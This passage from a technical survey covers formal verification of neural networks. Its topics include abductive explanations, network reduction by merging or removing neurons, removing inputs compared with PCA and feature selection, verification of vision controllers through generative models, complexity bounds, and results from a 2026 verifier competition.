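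FAME can also handle a network that is too large for the exact method. An appendix describes tests on ResNet-2B, which has five convolutional layers and connections that skip layers. It classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. With ε = 2/255, VeriX+ consistently ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed on average only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, so nearly all of the benefit came from repeated tightening, which freed 476 in about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor.

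The appendix gives a third figure, an average of 241 free pixels for the full procedure, including the final tests of individual pixels. Those tests can only add to the 476, so the two averages must come from different sets of images or different settings. Depending on which average is representative, the explanations contain about 550 or about 780 of the 1,024 pixels, so most of the image has to stay fixed in either case.

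### Explanations from a reduced network

Another way to save time is to run the one-at-a-time procedure on a smaller network. Bassan and colleagues build one by merging hidden neurons that behave similarly on the region under study. As described earlier, a proof on the merged network also holds for the original, but a failed attempt at a proof is inconclusive.

Bassan and colleagues' procedure starts each search with a merged network that keeps only 10% of the neurons. For each input, it tests whether the merged network still guarantees the prediction when this input is allowed to vary. If so, the input is irrelevant. If not, the procedure checks the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample changes the prediction there too, the input has to stay fixed. Otherwise, the procedure restores another 10% of the neurons and tries again, and in the worst case it ends up with the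 original network. Bassan and colleagues prove that the final explanation is minimal and identical to the one the ordinary procedure finds when it tests the inputs in the same order.

Their small example shows the refinement at work. With one of the three inputs free, the merged network already separated the two classes. If the second input also becomes free, the merged network puts the scores in [17, 59] and [4, 28]. These intervals overlap, so the question is undecided. Merging only two of the three hidden neurons gives [37, 55] and [8, 22], which proves that fixing the third input alone is enough. (The example uses a simplified way of merging that, as the paper notes, is not sound in general. The experiments use a sound one.)

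The experiments used CORA as the verifier and averaged over 100 images per dataset:

| Dataset | ε | Time on the original network | Time with merging and refinement | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 36% |
| GTSRB | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 56% |

Merging saves time because each query runs faster on a smaller network. On GTSRB, a query took 1.9 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%. When both methods were stopped at a time limit, the one with merging produced smaller explanations, with 204 pixels instead of 409 on MNIST after 100 seconds, and 231 instead of 502 on GTSRB after 10,000 seconds. On a small language network with few ReLUs, merging saved only 0.05 seconds out of 0.71.

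The proof of minimality assumes that the verifier can decide every query about the original network. CORA computes an enclosure of the possible outputs, which may be too loose to decide some queries. An irrelevant input can then stay fixed, as with DeepPoly in VeriX, but the guarantee for the prediction still holds.

These savings do not carry over directly to Backeman and colleagues' method, which can enlarge the hidden layers. Bassan and colleagues also build a new merged network for each query, based on how the neurons behave near one image, whereas an upper network must be valid for the whole box.

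### Why a locally irrelevant input has to stay in the network

An engineer cannot delete an input that is irrelevant in this sense, because the guarantee depends on the values of the fixed inputs. In the example with three inputs, suppose the linear bounds are exact. Inputs 1 and 3 are irrelevant as long as input 2 keeps its value. If input 2 moves to its worst value, it uses 7 of the 10 points in the budget for class 1. Inputs 1 and 3 can then use another 5, which would exceed the budget and change the prediction.

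Deleting an input also means replacing it with a constant, and the guarantee covers only constants within ε of the input's value in x. If a white pixel has the value 1 and ε = 0.05, the guarantee does not cover fixing that pixel at 0. For the MNIST network of Bassan and colleagues, raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 pixels to 219.

In the VeriX+ experiments, Wu and colleagues trained a network on deliberately perturbed digits to make it more robust. For 52% of the correctly classified test images, changing any or all of the pixels by up to 5% could not alter the prediction, so all 784 pixels were irrelevant. Deleting all of them would leave a network that returns the same class for every image. The number of irrelevant pixels varies between images. For an ordinary network, the average explanation contained 177 pixels when the prediction was correct and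 399 when it was wrong. The difference is large enough that Wu and colleagues use explanation size to detect errors.

Local irrelevance justifies deleting an input only if it holds for every x in the box and over the input's full range. For predicted classes, this is the global stability that Urban tests. For a numerical output with tolerance δ, it is equivalent to an impact of at most δ. If xᵢ is irrelevant at the value that gives the highest output with the other inputs fixed, then changing xᵢ lowers the output by at most δ, so the highest and lowest outputs differ by at most δ.

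The global claim is much harder to satisfy, because a single setting of the other inputs can make it false. In an image classifier, probably few pixels have a small effect on the output for every possible image when they range from black to white. An input with a large impact also has to stay in the network, or its removal adds a large slack, even if the input could change only a few decisions.

Global bounds can still explain single predictions, because impacts can be added in the same way as FAME's contributions. For the CPU configuration with a predicted load of 60% and an alarm above 90%, the budget is 30 points. The probable proven bounds of all the functions except function 11 add up to about 29.7, so those twelve functions can be switched in any combination without causing an alarm. Function 11 alone is therefore an abductive explanation for "no alarm", though perhaps not a minimal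 one. At a predicted load of 85%, the budget of 5 points covers only functions 0, 1 and 3, whose bounds total 4.7. Both results need only a few additions and no new verifier calls. A search for each configuration would probably free more functions, since a function's effect near one configuration can be far below its worst case, but the search would have to be repeated for every prediction.

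## Comparison with PCA, learned encodings and feature selection

Formal explanations and difference networks analyze a trained network over every value its inputs may take, whereas the usual ways of reducing inputs in statistics and machine learning start from data. Backeman and colleagues briefly compare their method with two of these, principal component analysis (PCA) and feature selection, without an experiment. They point out that input removal keeps a subset of the original inputs and works on a finished network whose training data may no longer be available.

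| Method | What it keeps | Needs data | Do the reduced inputs keep their meaning? | Guarantee about the original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input removal | a subset of the inputs | no | yes | bounds for the whole box |
| PCA | weighted sums of all inputs | yes | rarely | none without further bounds |
| Feature selection by importance scores | a subset of the inputs | yes | yes | none |
| Retraining on fewer inputs | whatever the engineer chooses | yes | depends on the choice | none without a proved distance |
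| Verification through an image generator | a physical state and a few latent variables | yes | the state does, latent variables often don't | only for images the generator can produce |

### Principal component analysis

PCA replaces the inputs with a smaller number of weighted sums. Subtract the mean from the data first, so that the data points d average to zero. The first principal component p₁ is the vector of length 1 that maximizes the sum of ⟨p₁, d⟩² over all data points, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. It points in the direction in which the data vary most. Each later component does the same among the directions at right angles to all earlier ones. Keeping k components turns an input x into k numbers,

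ρₖ(x) = (⟨p₁, x⟩, …, ⟨pₖ, x⟩),

from which one can approximately reconstruct the input as

x̂ = θₖ(ρₖ(x)) = ⟨p₁, x⟩p₁ + … + ⟨pₖ, x⟩pₖ.

*The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023) notes that no orthogonal linear encoding with k numbers gives a smaller total squared error on the data than PCA.

PCA chooses components without using the network's output. For example, suppose the function is 100x₁ + x₂ and the four data points combine x₁ = 0.49 or 0.51 with x₂ = 0 or 1. The variance of x₁ is 0.0001 and that of x₂ is 0.25, so the first component points along x₂ and accounts for 99.96% of the total variance. Keeping only this component means keeping x₂ and replacing x₁ with its mean, 0.5. But even on these four points, x₁ affects the output more, changing it by 2 while x₂ changes it by 1. On the box [0, 1]², the impacts of x₁ and x₂ are 100 and 1, so selecting inputs by impact would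 keep x₁ and drop x₂.

PCA's choice also depends on the units. If we record x₁ in hundredths, as 49 or 51, its variance becomes 1 and PCA keeps x₁ instead. An input's impact does not change with its units, because the network's weights change to match.

A small reconstruction error limits the output error only in combination with a bound on how sensitive the network is. If ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ r, and L is a Lipschitz bound for all inputs together, then

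|NN(x) − NN(x̂)| ≤ L·‖x − x̂‖ ≤ L·r.

In the example, r is 0.01 and L is about 100, so the output error is at most about 1, which is also its true size. But r = 0.01 holds only for the four data points. The input (1, 0.5) is reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5), which makes the output 50 too low. Because the encoding is linear, its largest error over the whole box is easy to compute. This error is 0.5, which gives a valid output bound of about 50, but that is too loose to be useful.

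In most data sets each component also mixes all the inputs. For the CPU device, a component might be 0.4 times one switch position minus 0.3 times another, plus eleven more terms. Even if that component had little effect, the engineers would not know which function they could ignore, and they would still need all 13 switch positions to compute the component.

*The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* applies PCA to the MNIST digits. The goal is to prove that the class a network assigns to an image stays the same when each of the 784 pixels changes by at most ε. One approach searches for counterexamples only along the first k components. Any counterexample it finds is real, but the search cannot prove robustness, because a change in another direction may alter the class.

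Another approach puts the PCA encoder and decoder in front of the network, so the combined network computes NN(θₖ(ρₖ(x))). If every pixel moves by at most ε, component i moves by at most ε‖pᵢ‖₁, where ‖pᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of pᵢ. So it is enough to prove robustness when each of the k components varies by at most δ = ε · max ‖pᵢ‖₁. (The printed theorem omits the factor ε, but the preceding lemma includes it.) For MNIST, max ‖pᵢ‖₁ is at most √784 = 28, and it is about 20 for the first six components.

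The resulting proof covers every image within ε, but it applies only to the modified network. For example, modifying 100x₁ + x₂ in this way gives 50 + x₂, which never exceeds 51 on the box, while the original reaches 101.

### Retraining on fewer inputs

One can also train a new network directly on the components. In the MNIST experiments, such networks classified 46% of the test images correctly with two components and 74% with six. With about a tenth of the original number of inputs, they reached 90%, compared with 91% for a network that receives all the pixels. The paper argues that changing the network is no disadvantage as long as it stays accurate, since the original was itself only the result of heuristic training. That is reasonable if the new network replaces the original in the device, but if the original stays in use, a proof about the new network does not apply to it.

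*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) requires that a proof of safety for the substitute network also hold for the original. The upper network meets this requirement for upper limits. A retrained network meets it only with an additional proof, and low error on test data is not enough. One such proof would show that the retrained network's output differs from the original's by at most ε everywhere in the box. Then, if the retrained network stays below c − ε, the original stays below c. Xiang and Shao used this rule for their smaller substitutes.

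The impact of the missing input limits how small ε can be. If xᵢ has impact I, then for some setting of the other inputs, the original network has two outputs that lie I apart. A network without xᵢ returns a single value for both, so it differs from at least one of them by I/2 or more. If function 11 of the CPU device moves the predicted load by 10 points, every network that lacks this input differs from the original by at least 5 points for some setting of the inputs. Conversely, a proved distance of ε shows that the impact of the missing input is at most 2ε.

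A retrained network also tends to err in the unsafe direction, whereas an upper network can only overestimate. If the retrained network minimizes squared error, it learns roughly the average load for the remaining switch positions, so it will probably underestimate the load when the missing function is on.

### Average importance and worst-case impact

Feature selection keeps some of the original inputs and drops the rest, so the inputs that remain keep their meaning. One common way to choose them is to rank all inputs by an importance score. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, review the scores in use for neural networks:

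- Permutation importance shuffles the values of one input among the data points and measures how much the prediction error changes.
- Perturbation importance adds a small change to one input, leaves the others alone, and measures the same thing.
- Gradient sensitivity takes the slope of the output with respect to one input at every data point and combines the slopes, usually as the root of their mean square.
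- Shapley values are the average contributions already described for the device with 27 tasks.

The weakness noted there, that an average can hide a large but rare effect, applies to all these scores. Consider a network with 13 switches, as many as the CPU device has:

NN = 10a + 50·ReLU(s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₂ − 11)

Switch a always adds 10. The other twelve together add 50 when all of them are on, and otherwise nothing. So s₁ matters only when the other eleven are on, which is the case in one of 2,048 settings. If the data contain each of the 8,192 configurations once and the network fits them exactly, the scores are:

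| Measure | a | s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance (mean absolute error) | 5 | 0.012 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 5 | 0.012 |
| Mean absolute slope | 10 | 0.012 |
| Root-mean-square slope | 10 | 0.78 |
| Impact | 10 | 50 |

An engineer who drops s₁ because of its low score, and freezes it at "off", will find that the load never exceeds 10, when the true maximum is 60. The low scores still correctly reflect that s₁ hardly matters for accuracy in ordinary use, because freezing it changes only 2 of the 8,192 predictions.

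Pizarroso and colleagues recognize this weakness and propose a family of scores that runs from the average to the maximum. For N data points with slopes g₁, …, g_N, they compute

((|g₁|^α + … + |g_N|^α)/N)^(1/α)

for values of α from 1 upwards. At α = 1 this is the mean absolute slope, at α = 2 the root mean square, and as α grows it approaches the largest absolute slope in the data. Plotted against α, the curve for switch a stays flat at 10, while the one for s₁ climbs from 0.012 to 50. A steep climb reveals an input that matters only in one region.

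However, the maximum covers only the data points, not the whole box. In the example, the slope for s₁ is nonzero in only two configurations (counting the slope of ReLU at its bend as zero). A random sample of 3,000 different configurations, about as many as Backeman and colleagues had for the CPU network, has about a 40% chance of missing both, in which case the score for s₁ is zero for every α. The difference network needs no sample and bounds the impact of s₁ at 50, which is exact here because s₁ can only raise the output.

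### Verification through an image generator

For a camera image, a small subset of the pixels is unlikely to be enough, and the interesting conditions are hard to state in terms of pixels. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) wanted to prove that a network steering a taxiing aircraft from images of 8 by 16 pixels keeps it on the runway. The allowed inputs are all images that the camera might take of this runway, and that set can't be described by giving a range for each of the 128 pixels.

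Their solution is to train a second network, the generator, on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. It takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent variables, and returns an image. The latent variables have no fixed meaning and account for differences between images taken in the same position, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Connecting the generator G to the controller F gives a single network,

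H(s, z) = F(G(s, z)),

with two state variables s and two latent variables z as its inputs. Katz and colleagues divided the possible states into 16,384 cells and used a verifier to bound the steering angle in each. From these bounds they computed which cells the aircraft can reach next. For starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of reachable states shrank to a region near the centre line within 16 seconds.

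Reducing the inputs from 128 to four restricts the proof to images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and measure how serious it is. For each training image, they search for the closest image that the generator can produce, and they report how many training images have one within a given distance. They expect few exact matches, so the proof may not cover even the images used for training. As with PCA, extending the proof to those images would require bounds on their distance from the generator's images and on the controller's sensitivity.

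The range of the latent variables also affects what the proof covers. Katz and colleagues trained the generator with values between −1 and 1 but verified only those between −0.8 and 0.8, because images near the ends often had visible flaws. They report that narrowing the range hardly changed the distances to the training images. But the proof's coverage then depends partly on a judgement about which images look right.

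Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image to a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs it. They verify the decoder and the controller as one combined network over a region of these numbers. They explicitly assume that the controller's outputs for an image and for its reconstruction differ by at most ε, with a target of about 1% of the output. Their main theorem is that the controller's minimum over the decoded images equals the minimum of the combined network, which is true by definition. Their proof then extends this result to the real images, which does not follow. If they proved the assumption for every relevant image, ε could serve as slack in the verified bound, but measuring the error on a data set does not prove it.

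A failed proof is easier to interpret here than with most reductions because it comes with an image people can inspect. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* suggests using the image to decide whether the controller or the generator is at fault. A badly drawn image may indicate a region where the generator needs more training data.

Recent work has focused on the latent variables. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove them, so that each state produces exactly one image. On four control problems, this narrowed the computed range for how well the system meets its requirement by a factor of 1.9 to 69. They also train the generator so that the controller acts as it would on the real image, instead of only matching pixels. On one of the problems, this lowered the deviation from the real trajectories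 from 3.05% to 0.07% of the state's range. However, with only one image per state, the model leaves out changes in lighting or weather.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the latent variables but tie each to a physical quantity, so a box of latent values describes a range of conditions that an engineer can interpret. They also improved the verification and tested it on a car that has to brake before an obstacle, dividing the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an older generator for greyscale images, an earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a real failure of the modelled system in the other 3,464.

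This answer is complete, but the model of the camera is rather poor. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, the older generator scores 0.449 on held-out frames, and the greyscale model by Akinwande and colleagues scores 0.713. With their colour model, 1,825 cells are undecided, most of them because the analysis has not reached them yet. They state that no formal guarantee connects either kind of model to the camera. How far the proofs support a claim about the real car therefore depends on the measured similarity.

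When the encoder and decoder are part of the product, the reconstruction error is part of the system's actual behaviour, so a proof about the whole system needs no separate assumption about it. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) studies radio systems that send a short code instead of the full data. It verifies the encoder, the decoder and the network that uses the decoder's output as one chain, and proves robustness for 44% of 600 properties.

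### When the data fill only a small part of the box

Input removal has to allow for every point in the box, so it can be the wrong choice when inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose two sensors measure the same temperature, scaled to [0, 1], and a network computes 10x₁ − 9x₂. On the box the impacts are 10 and 9, so removing either input would give a large error bound. But if the readings never differ by more than 0.01, the output is always close to the temperature. PCA would find the direction in which both readings rise together and replace them with a single input, their average. The reduced function is (x₁ + x₂)/2, and its error is 9.5·|x₁ − x₂|, which is at most 0.095.

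Images are a more extreme case because nearly every point in a box of pixel values is random noise, which no steering network can be expected to handle. A bound over that box would probably be too wide to prove anything about the aircraft, whereas the generator at least gives a result about images that resemble a runway.

Statistical reduction and input removal can also work together. Let m = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/2. Replacing x₁ with m + d and x₂ with m − d only changes the weights of the first layer, so the network still computes the same function, now written as m + 19d. When d is between −0.005 and 0.005, its impact is 0.19, and it can be removed like any other input by using the upper and lower networks. The same approach works with all n principal components, because the full set loses no information. Backeman and colleagues do not consider this combination.

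Data would then serve only to choose the directions and suggest a range for each. But without the limit on the difference between the sensor readings, d could lie anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, and its impact would be far too large to ignore. A device can enforce the limit by rejecting any pair of readings that differ by more than 0.01, and the bound then holds for every pair it accepts.

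## Whether fewer inputs make verification cheaper

A verifier that can't prove a property in one pass has to divide the problem. It can cut the input box into smaller boxes, in which case the running time depends mainly on the number of inputs, or split undecided ReLUs into cases, in which case it depends mainly on the number of undecided ReLUs. Removing an input may increase the number of undecided ReLUs, because the number of hidden neurons may double. The network with fewer inputs can therefore take either less or more time to verify.

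### Cutting the input box

Cutting each of n input ranges into k parts gives kⁿ boxes. With ten parts per range, five inputs give 100,000 boxes and four give 10,000. Removing an input at most doubles the connections between hidden layers, so bounding the new network on one box takes at most about twice as long. By this estimate, removing an input reduces total verification time if the verifier would otherwise have cut that input's range into more than two parts.

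Good verifiers, though, cut some inputs more than others. The ReCIPH heuristic that Urban uses and the slope rule of Paulsen and colleagues both first cut the input with the largest estimated effect on the output. They seldom cut low-impact inputs, which are the ones an engineer would most like to remove, so k is close to 1 for those inputs and removing them saves few boxes. Removing an input that the verifier cuts often would save more, but that input usually has a large impact, so the bound would become much looser.

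Only inputs that vary count towards n. One image network in the 2026 verification competition has 150,528 inputs, but according to Ladner and colleagues, some of its queries change only a single pixel. Such a query is one-dimensional for the purposes of cutting.

Cuts that divide one input's range at a time can also fail however many there are. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show this with the network

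NN(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x),

which returns the larger of x and y on [0, 1]². Linear bounds on the whole box give an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. The second ReLU switches along the diagonal y = x. After any number of halvings, some box near the corner (1, 1) still has points on both sides of the diagonal, so the ReLU stays undecided there. After ten halvings of x, the bound on one such box is 1026/1025, still above 1.

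Hjort and Rezine cut along the diagonal instead. The second ReLU is then active in one half and inactive in the other, and the output is y or x. Their tool, DCut, takes the direction of each cut from the linear bounds on an undecided neuron. It rotates the coordinates so that the cut is parallel to an axis, computes new bounds, and repeats the analysis in the old coordinates with the neuron's state recorded. The example needs this second pass because the first still gives 1.5. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, DCut needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than ReluVal, which halves one input at a time. The reduction in time may be smaller, since every cut also requires solving linear programs. These contain only the inputs and the cuts made so far, so they are small when the network has few inputs.

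Removing x from this network would not help. The upper network is 1 + ReLU(y), which equals 2 at y = 1, and splitting the range of y cannot lower that value.

If the device rounds its inputs before the network receives them (input quantization), a program can run the network on every possible input instead of computing bounds on its outputs over boxes of inputs. Five inputs with 100 levels each have 10¹⁰ combinations, which take nearly three hours at a million runs per second. Four inputs take under two minutes. The CPU device's 13 switches are the extreme case, with only two levels each. Testing every input on the deployed program also covers its rounding errors. But adding a rounding step to an existing network changes its outputs, so the result applies only to a device that includes that step.

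Verification time depends as much on the time per box as on the number of boxes. Singh and colleagues noticed that an analysis repeats much of its bookkeeping for every box, because the network's architecture never changes. Their framework does this work once and generates a program that computes only the numbers. When both tools used the same cutting procedure and had 25 seconds per query, the framework proved 68 properties on which an established library for linear bounds ran out of time.

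### What the number of inputs means in theory

The general verification problem is NP-hard, and one of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, is built from Boolean satisfiability, a classic hard problem. Each instance encodes a logical formula in a network with one hidden layer. Each input represents one of the formula's true-or-false variables, and with up to 100 variables there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. A property of the outputs holds exactly if no assignment makes the formula true.

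In the natural encoding, removing an input makes the upper network treat the corresponding variable as true wherever the formula uses it directly and as false wherever the formula negates it. Every clause containing that variable then counts as satisfied, which has the same effect as deleting the clause. If the remaining formula has no solution, neither does the original, but a solution to the remaining formula doesn't show whether the original has one.

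Hardness in general leaves open whether networks with few inputs are easy. For one hidden layer, a geometric count gives a first answer. With two inputs, each neuron switches between off and on along a straight line, and n lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. Within a region the network is linear, so one linear program finds its maximum. With more inputs, planes and hyperplanes take the place of lines. For 100 hidden neurons in one layer, the largest possible number of regions is:

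| Inputs | Regions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 5 | 79,375,496 |
| 100 or more | 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 · 10³⁰ |

A network with one hidden layer doesn't grow when it loses an input, so going from three inputs to two lowers the limit on combinations of neuron states by a factor of 33. Removing inputs doesn't always lower this limit, though. If the CPU network's ten hidden neurons form one layer, they have at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of states, whether the network has 13 inputs or ten. Cutting the inputs to five would lower the limit only to 638.

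Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extend the count to deeper networks. With d inputs and m hidden layers of at most n neurons, a program can list all the regions and solve the verification problem in time proportional to

n^(m·d),

times a polynomial in the size of the problem. If d and m are fixed, the time grows only polynomially with the width, but the exponent contains d. One might hope for a better algorithm, in which d affects only a constant factor and the exponent stays the same. Froese and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists under standard assumptions, even for one hidden layer.

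The proof translates a graph problem into a network. The graph's nodes have k colours, and the problem is to determine whether it contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. The network has k inputs, one for each colour, and the value of each input is a numerical code that selects a node of that colour. No two pairs of nodes have codes with the same sum, so the network can identify a connected pair from the sum of two inputs. The network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the k nodes exist, and at least 1 lower if they don't. For k = 4, a verifier that can determine whether the maximum is 10 or at most 9 solves the graph problem. Every known algorithm for that problem has a running time with an exponent that grows with k. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds (a widely used assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve logical formulas),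 the exponent must grow in proportion to k, the number of inputs.

Even with a single input, verification is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow. A tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 needs two ReLUs, and applying it m times in a row gives 2^m straight pieces. Froese and colleagues prove similar hardness results for computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly, so exact slope bounds are no easier in general. These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier to verify, but *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that random changes to the weights do not remove the difficulty.

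The formula also gives a rough estimate of the trade-off in input removal. Removing one input lowers d by 1 but can double every hidden layer except the last. The bound then changes from n^(m·d) to at most

2^((m−1)(d−1)) · n^(m·(d−1)),

which is lower if n^m is greater than 2^((m−1)(d−1)). An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the bound falls by a factor of about 15,000. With the same hidden layers, it would still fall for seven inputs but rise for eight. Both bounds are astronomically large, and a real verifier examines only a tiny part of the regions, so the comparison at most suggests that removal is more promising for networks with few inputs.

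### How many neurons stay undecided

How much work a neuron-splitting verifier must do depends on how many ReLUs remain undecided. The construction doubles the number of hidden neurons, but the number of undecided ReLUs less than doubles.

Each neuron has two copies in the upper network, one increasing and one decreasing. Under interval bounds, the increasing copy has the same upper bound as the original neuron, because the upper network holds the removed input at the values that produce this bound. Its lower bound is the same or higher. The decreasing copy has the same lower bound as the original, and its upper bound is the same or lower. So if interval bounds prove that a neuron is always active or always inactive, they prove the same for both copies.

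The two copies also depend on each other. In the upper network, the increasing copy never has a smaller value than the decreasing one, so the increasing copy can't be off while the decreasing one is on. Each pair therefore has three possible combinations of states, and u undecided neurons lead to at most 3^u cases instead of 4^u. For ten neurons that is 59,049 cases, compared with 1,024 in the original network. A general verifier doesn't account for this dependence unless someone adds it as a constraint.

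Splitting can also leave fewer undecided neurons than before. In the worked network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and hidden neurons A to E, the counts on [0, 10]² are:

| | Original | Upper network without x₂ | Lower network without x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden neurons | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Undecided under interval bounds | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Combinations of their states | 32 | 4 | 32 |
| Combinations that really occur | 7 | 2 | 6 |

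In the upper network, the constants for x₂ raise the biases of A⁺ and B enough to keep both neurons active for every x₁, which keeps C and D active too. Only A⁻ and E are undecided, and linear bounds prove that E is always zero. A⁻ feeds only E, so neither affects the output. The upper network therefore equals 10.01x₁ + 3.41 on the whole box, and a verifier has no neurons to split. The lower network is no easier to verify, because its constants lower the biases and leave most neurons close to their switching points. In this example, removing x₂ makes it much easier to prove an upper limit on the output, but not a lower limit. The difference network contains both networks, so it has the undecided neurons of both.

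Once all inputs are removed, the upper network is a constant and contains no undecided ReLU, though its bound is then only the interval bound. In a deep network, removing the first input may increase the number of undecided neurons because of the split, but removing each further input can only reduce that number or leave it unchanged. This is a reason to remove several inputs together.

Freezing the input and adding a slack leaves the hidden layers unchanged, so it is probably the better choice when the network has many hidden layers and many properties can share one proof of the slack.

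### Removing hidden neurons instead

If undecided neurons are the bottleneck, reducing the hidden layers directly may be more effective. Several methods do this and still provide a guarantee about the original network.

Elboher and colleagues merge neurons that affect the output in the same direction. Suppose two increasing neurons in the same layer have only positive outgoing weights. The merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights from each source and the sum of the two outgoing weights to each target. Since the values from the preceding layer are never negative, the merged neuron's value is at least as large as either original's, and the output can only rise. Neurons fall into four kinds, based on the direction of their effect and the sign of their outgoing weights, so merging can shrink each hidden layer to at most four neurons. If the result is too coarse, the refinement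 loop separates neurons again.

In experiments by Elboher and colleagues on ACAS Xu, with a limit of 20 hours per query, the version of Marabou available at the time solved 35 of 90 queries alone and 58 with neuron merging. On the queries it solved both ways, merging cut the median time from 63,671 to 1,045 seconds. Yet when merging succeeded, the resulting networks had 385 neurons on average, counting inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the original. Size alone is evidently a poor measure of difficulty. The researchers suggest that these networks were easier because many neurons were still merged.

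In tests of robustness to small input changes, merging reduced the median time from 15.07 to 0.026 seconds on queries that both versions finished. However, it solved only 805 of the 900 queries, while plain Marabou solved 893.

Merging and input removal could work together. Both need neurons with a known direction of effect, so removing an input from a network already prepared for merging requires only changing biases, not adding neurons. Merging might then undo the growth caused by the preparation. Neither Elboher and colleagues nor Backeman and colleagues report run times for this combination.

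CORA takes a second approach, replacing neurons that have similar ranges with an interval in the next layer's bias. According to *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, this suits networks with sigmoid activations, where many neurons stay close to 0 or 1 on a small region, such as one image with a little noise. Each new region generally needs a new reduced network. On a box that covers every allowed input, the method would replace far fewer neurons.

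Older methods group neurons by their values on a data set and keep one neuron from each group. Neurons that behave similarly on the data set may behave differently on other inputs, so these methods need a separate error bound. According to *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, 80% to 90% of the neurons remain when such a bound is required.

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) removes only neurons that never switch between active and inactive on the box, so the reduced network computes exactly the same function there. A ReLU that is always inactive outputs zero, so the method deletes it. A ReLU that is always active passes its sum through unchanged, so the sums before and after it combine into one. To keep the ordinary layer structure, the method replaces all the always-active neurons in a layer with as many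 new ones as the next layer has neurons, and raises their biases so that they stay active. It starts from the last hidden layer, which feeds the small output layer. In the paper's example with five hidden neurons, one is always inactive, three are always active and one is undecided. The method deletes the inactive neuron and replaces the three active ones with two, leaving three neurons.

Across the benchmarks, the number of ReLUs fell by a factor of 10.6 on average and 95 at best. The verifier α,β-CROWN became only 1.5 times as fast on average, and two other tools became 1.6 and 1.99 times as fast. The modest speed-up makes sense because neurons that never switch don't need case splits, so removing them makes each pass through the network faster but leaves the number of cases almost unchanged.

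Proving that a neuron never switches is NP-hard, so Zhong and colleagues rely on linear bounds, which miss some of these neurons. A complete verifier can also check, for each neuron, whether the sum entering the ReLU can ever be positive. If it returns "unsat", the neuron can be removed. Given enough time, this method finds every removable neuron, but it takes one query per neuron, so it is worthwhile mainly for a network that engineers will verify many times.

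| Method | Neurons it reduces | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Merging by direction of effect | those with the same effect and sign | upper bound for every input |
| Merging by similar ranges | those close to a common value in a region | encloses the output in that region |
| Grouping by values on data | those similar on the data set | needs a separate error bound |
| Removing neurons that never switch | those always active or always inactive | same output on the box |

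Removing neurons that never switch combines best with removing inputs. Fixing an input at a constant can stop neurons that might otherwise have switched from doing so, as in the upper network of the worked example. The exact reduction can then remove those neurons without loosening the bound any further.

### What current verifiers do

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Vibecheck, a new tool from Stony Brook University, came second with 92%. Its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Both tools run on graphics processors.

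Another entrant, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds once for the whole box, without splitting. This settled 1,551 queries, but only 544 of those answers were proofs, compared with 1,982 proofs from α,β-CROWN. Part of the gap arises because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and solved nothing on some benchmarks. The number of inputs and undecided neurons probably matters for the rest of the proofs it missed.

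The competition results also confirm that the number of inputs alone predicts little about how hard a query is. For one set of image classifiers with at least 3,072 inputs each, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of 60,000 queries within 1,000 seconds, though these networks were trained in a way that makes them easier to verify, and each input varied only slightly. The ACAS Xu networks have just five inputs, but some of their queries originally took days. Another benchmark uses a tool called Relusplitter to rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided neurons. This makes the query harder even though the inputs and the property stay the same.

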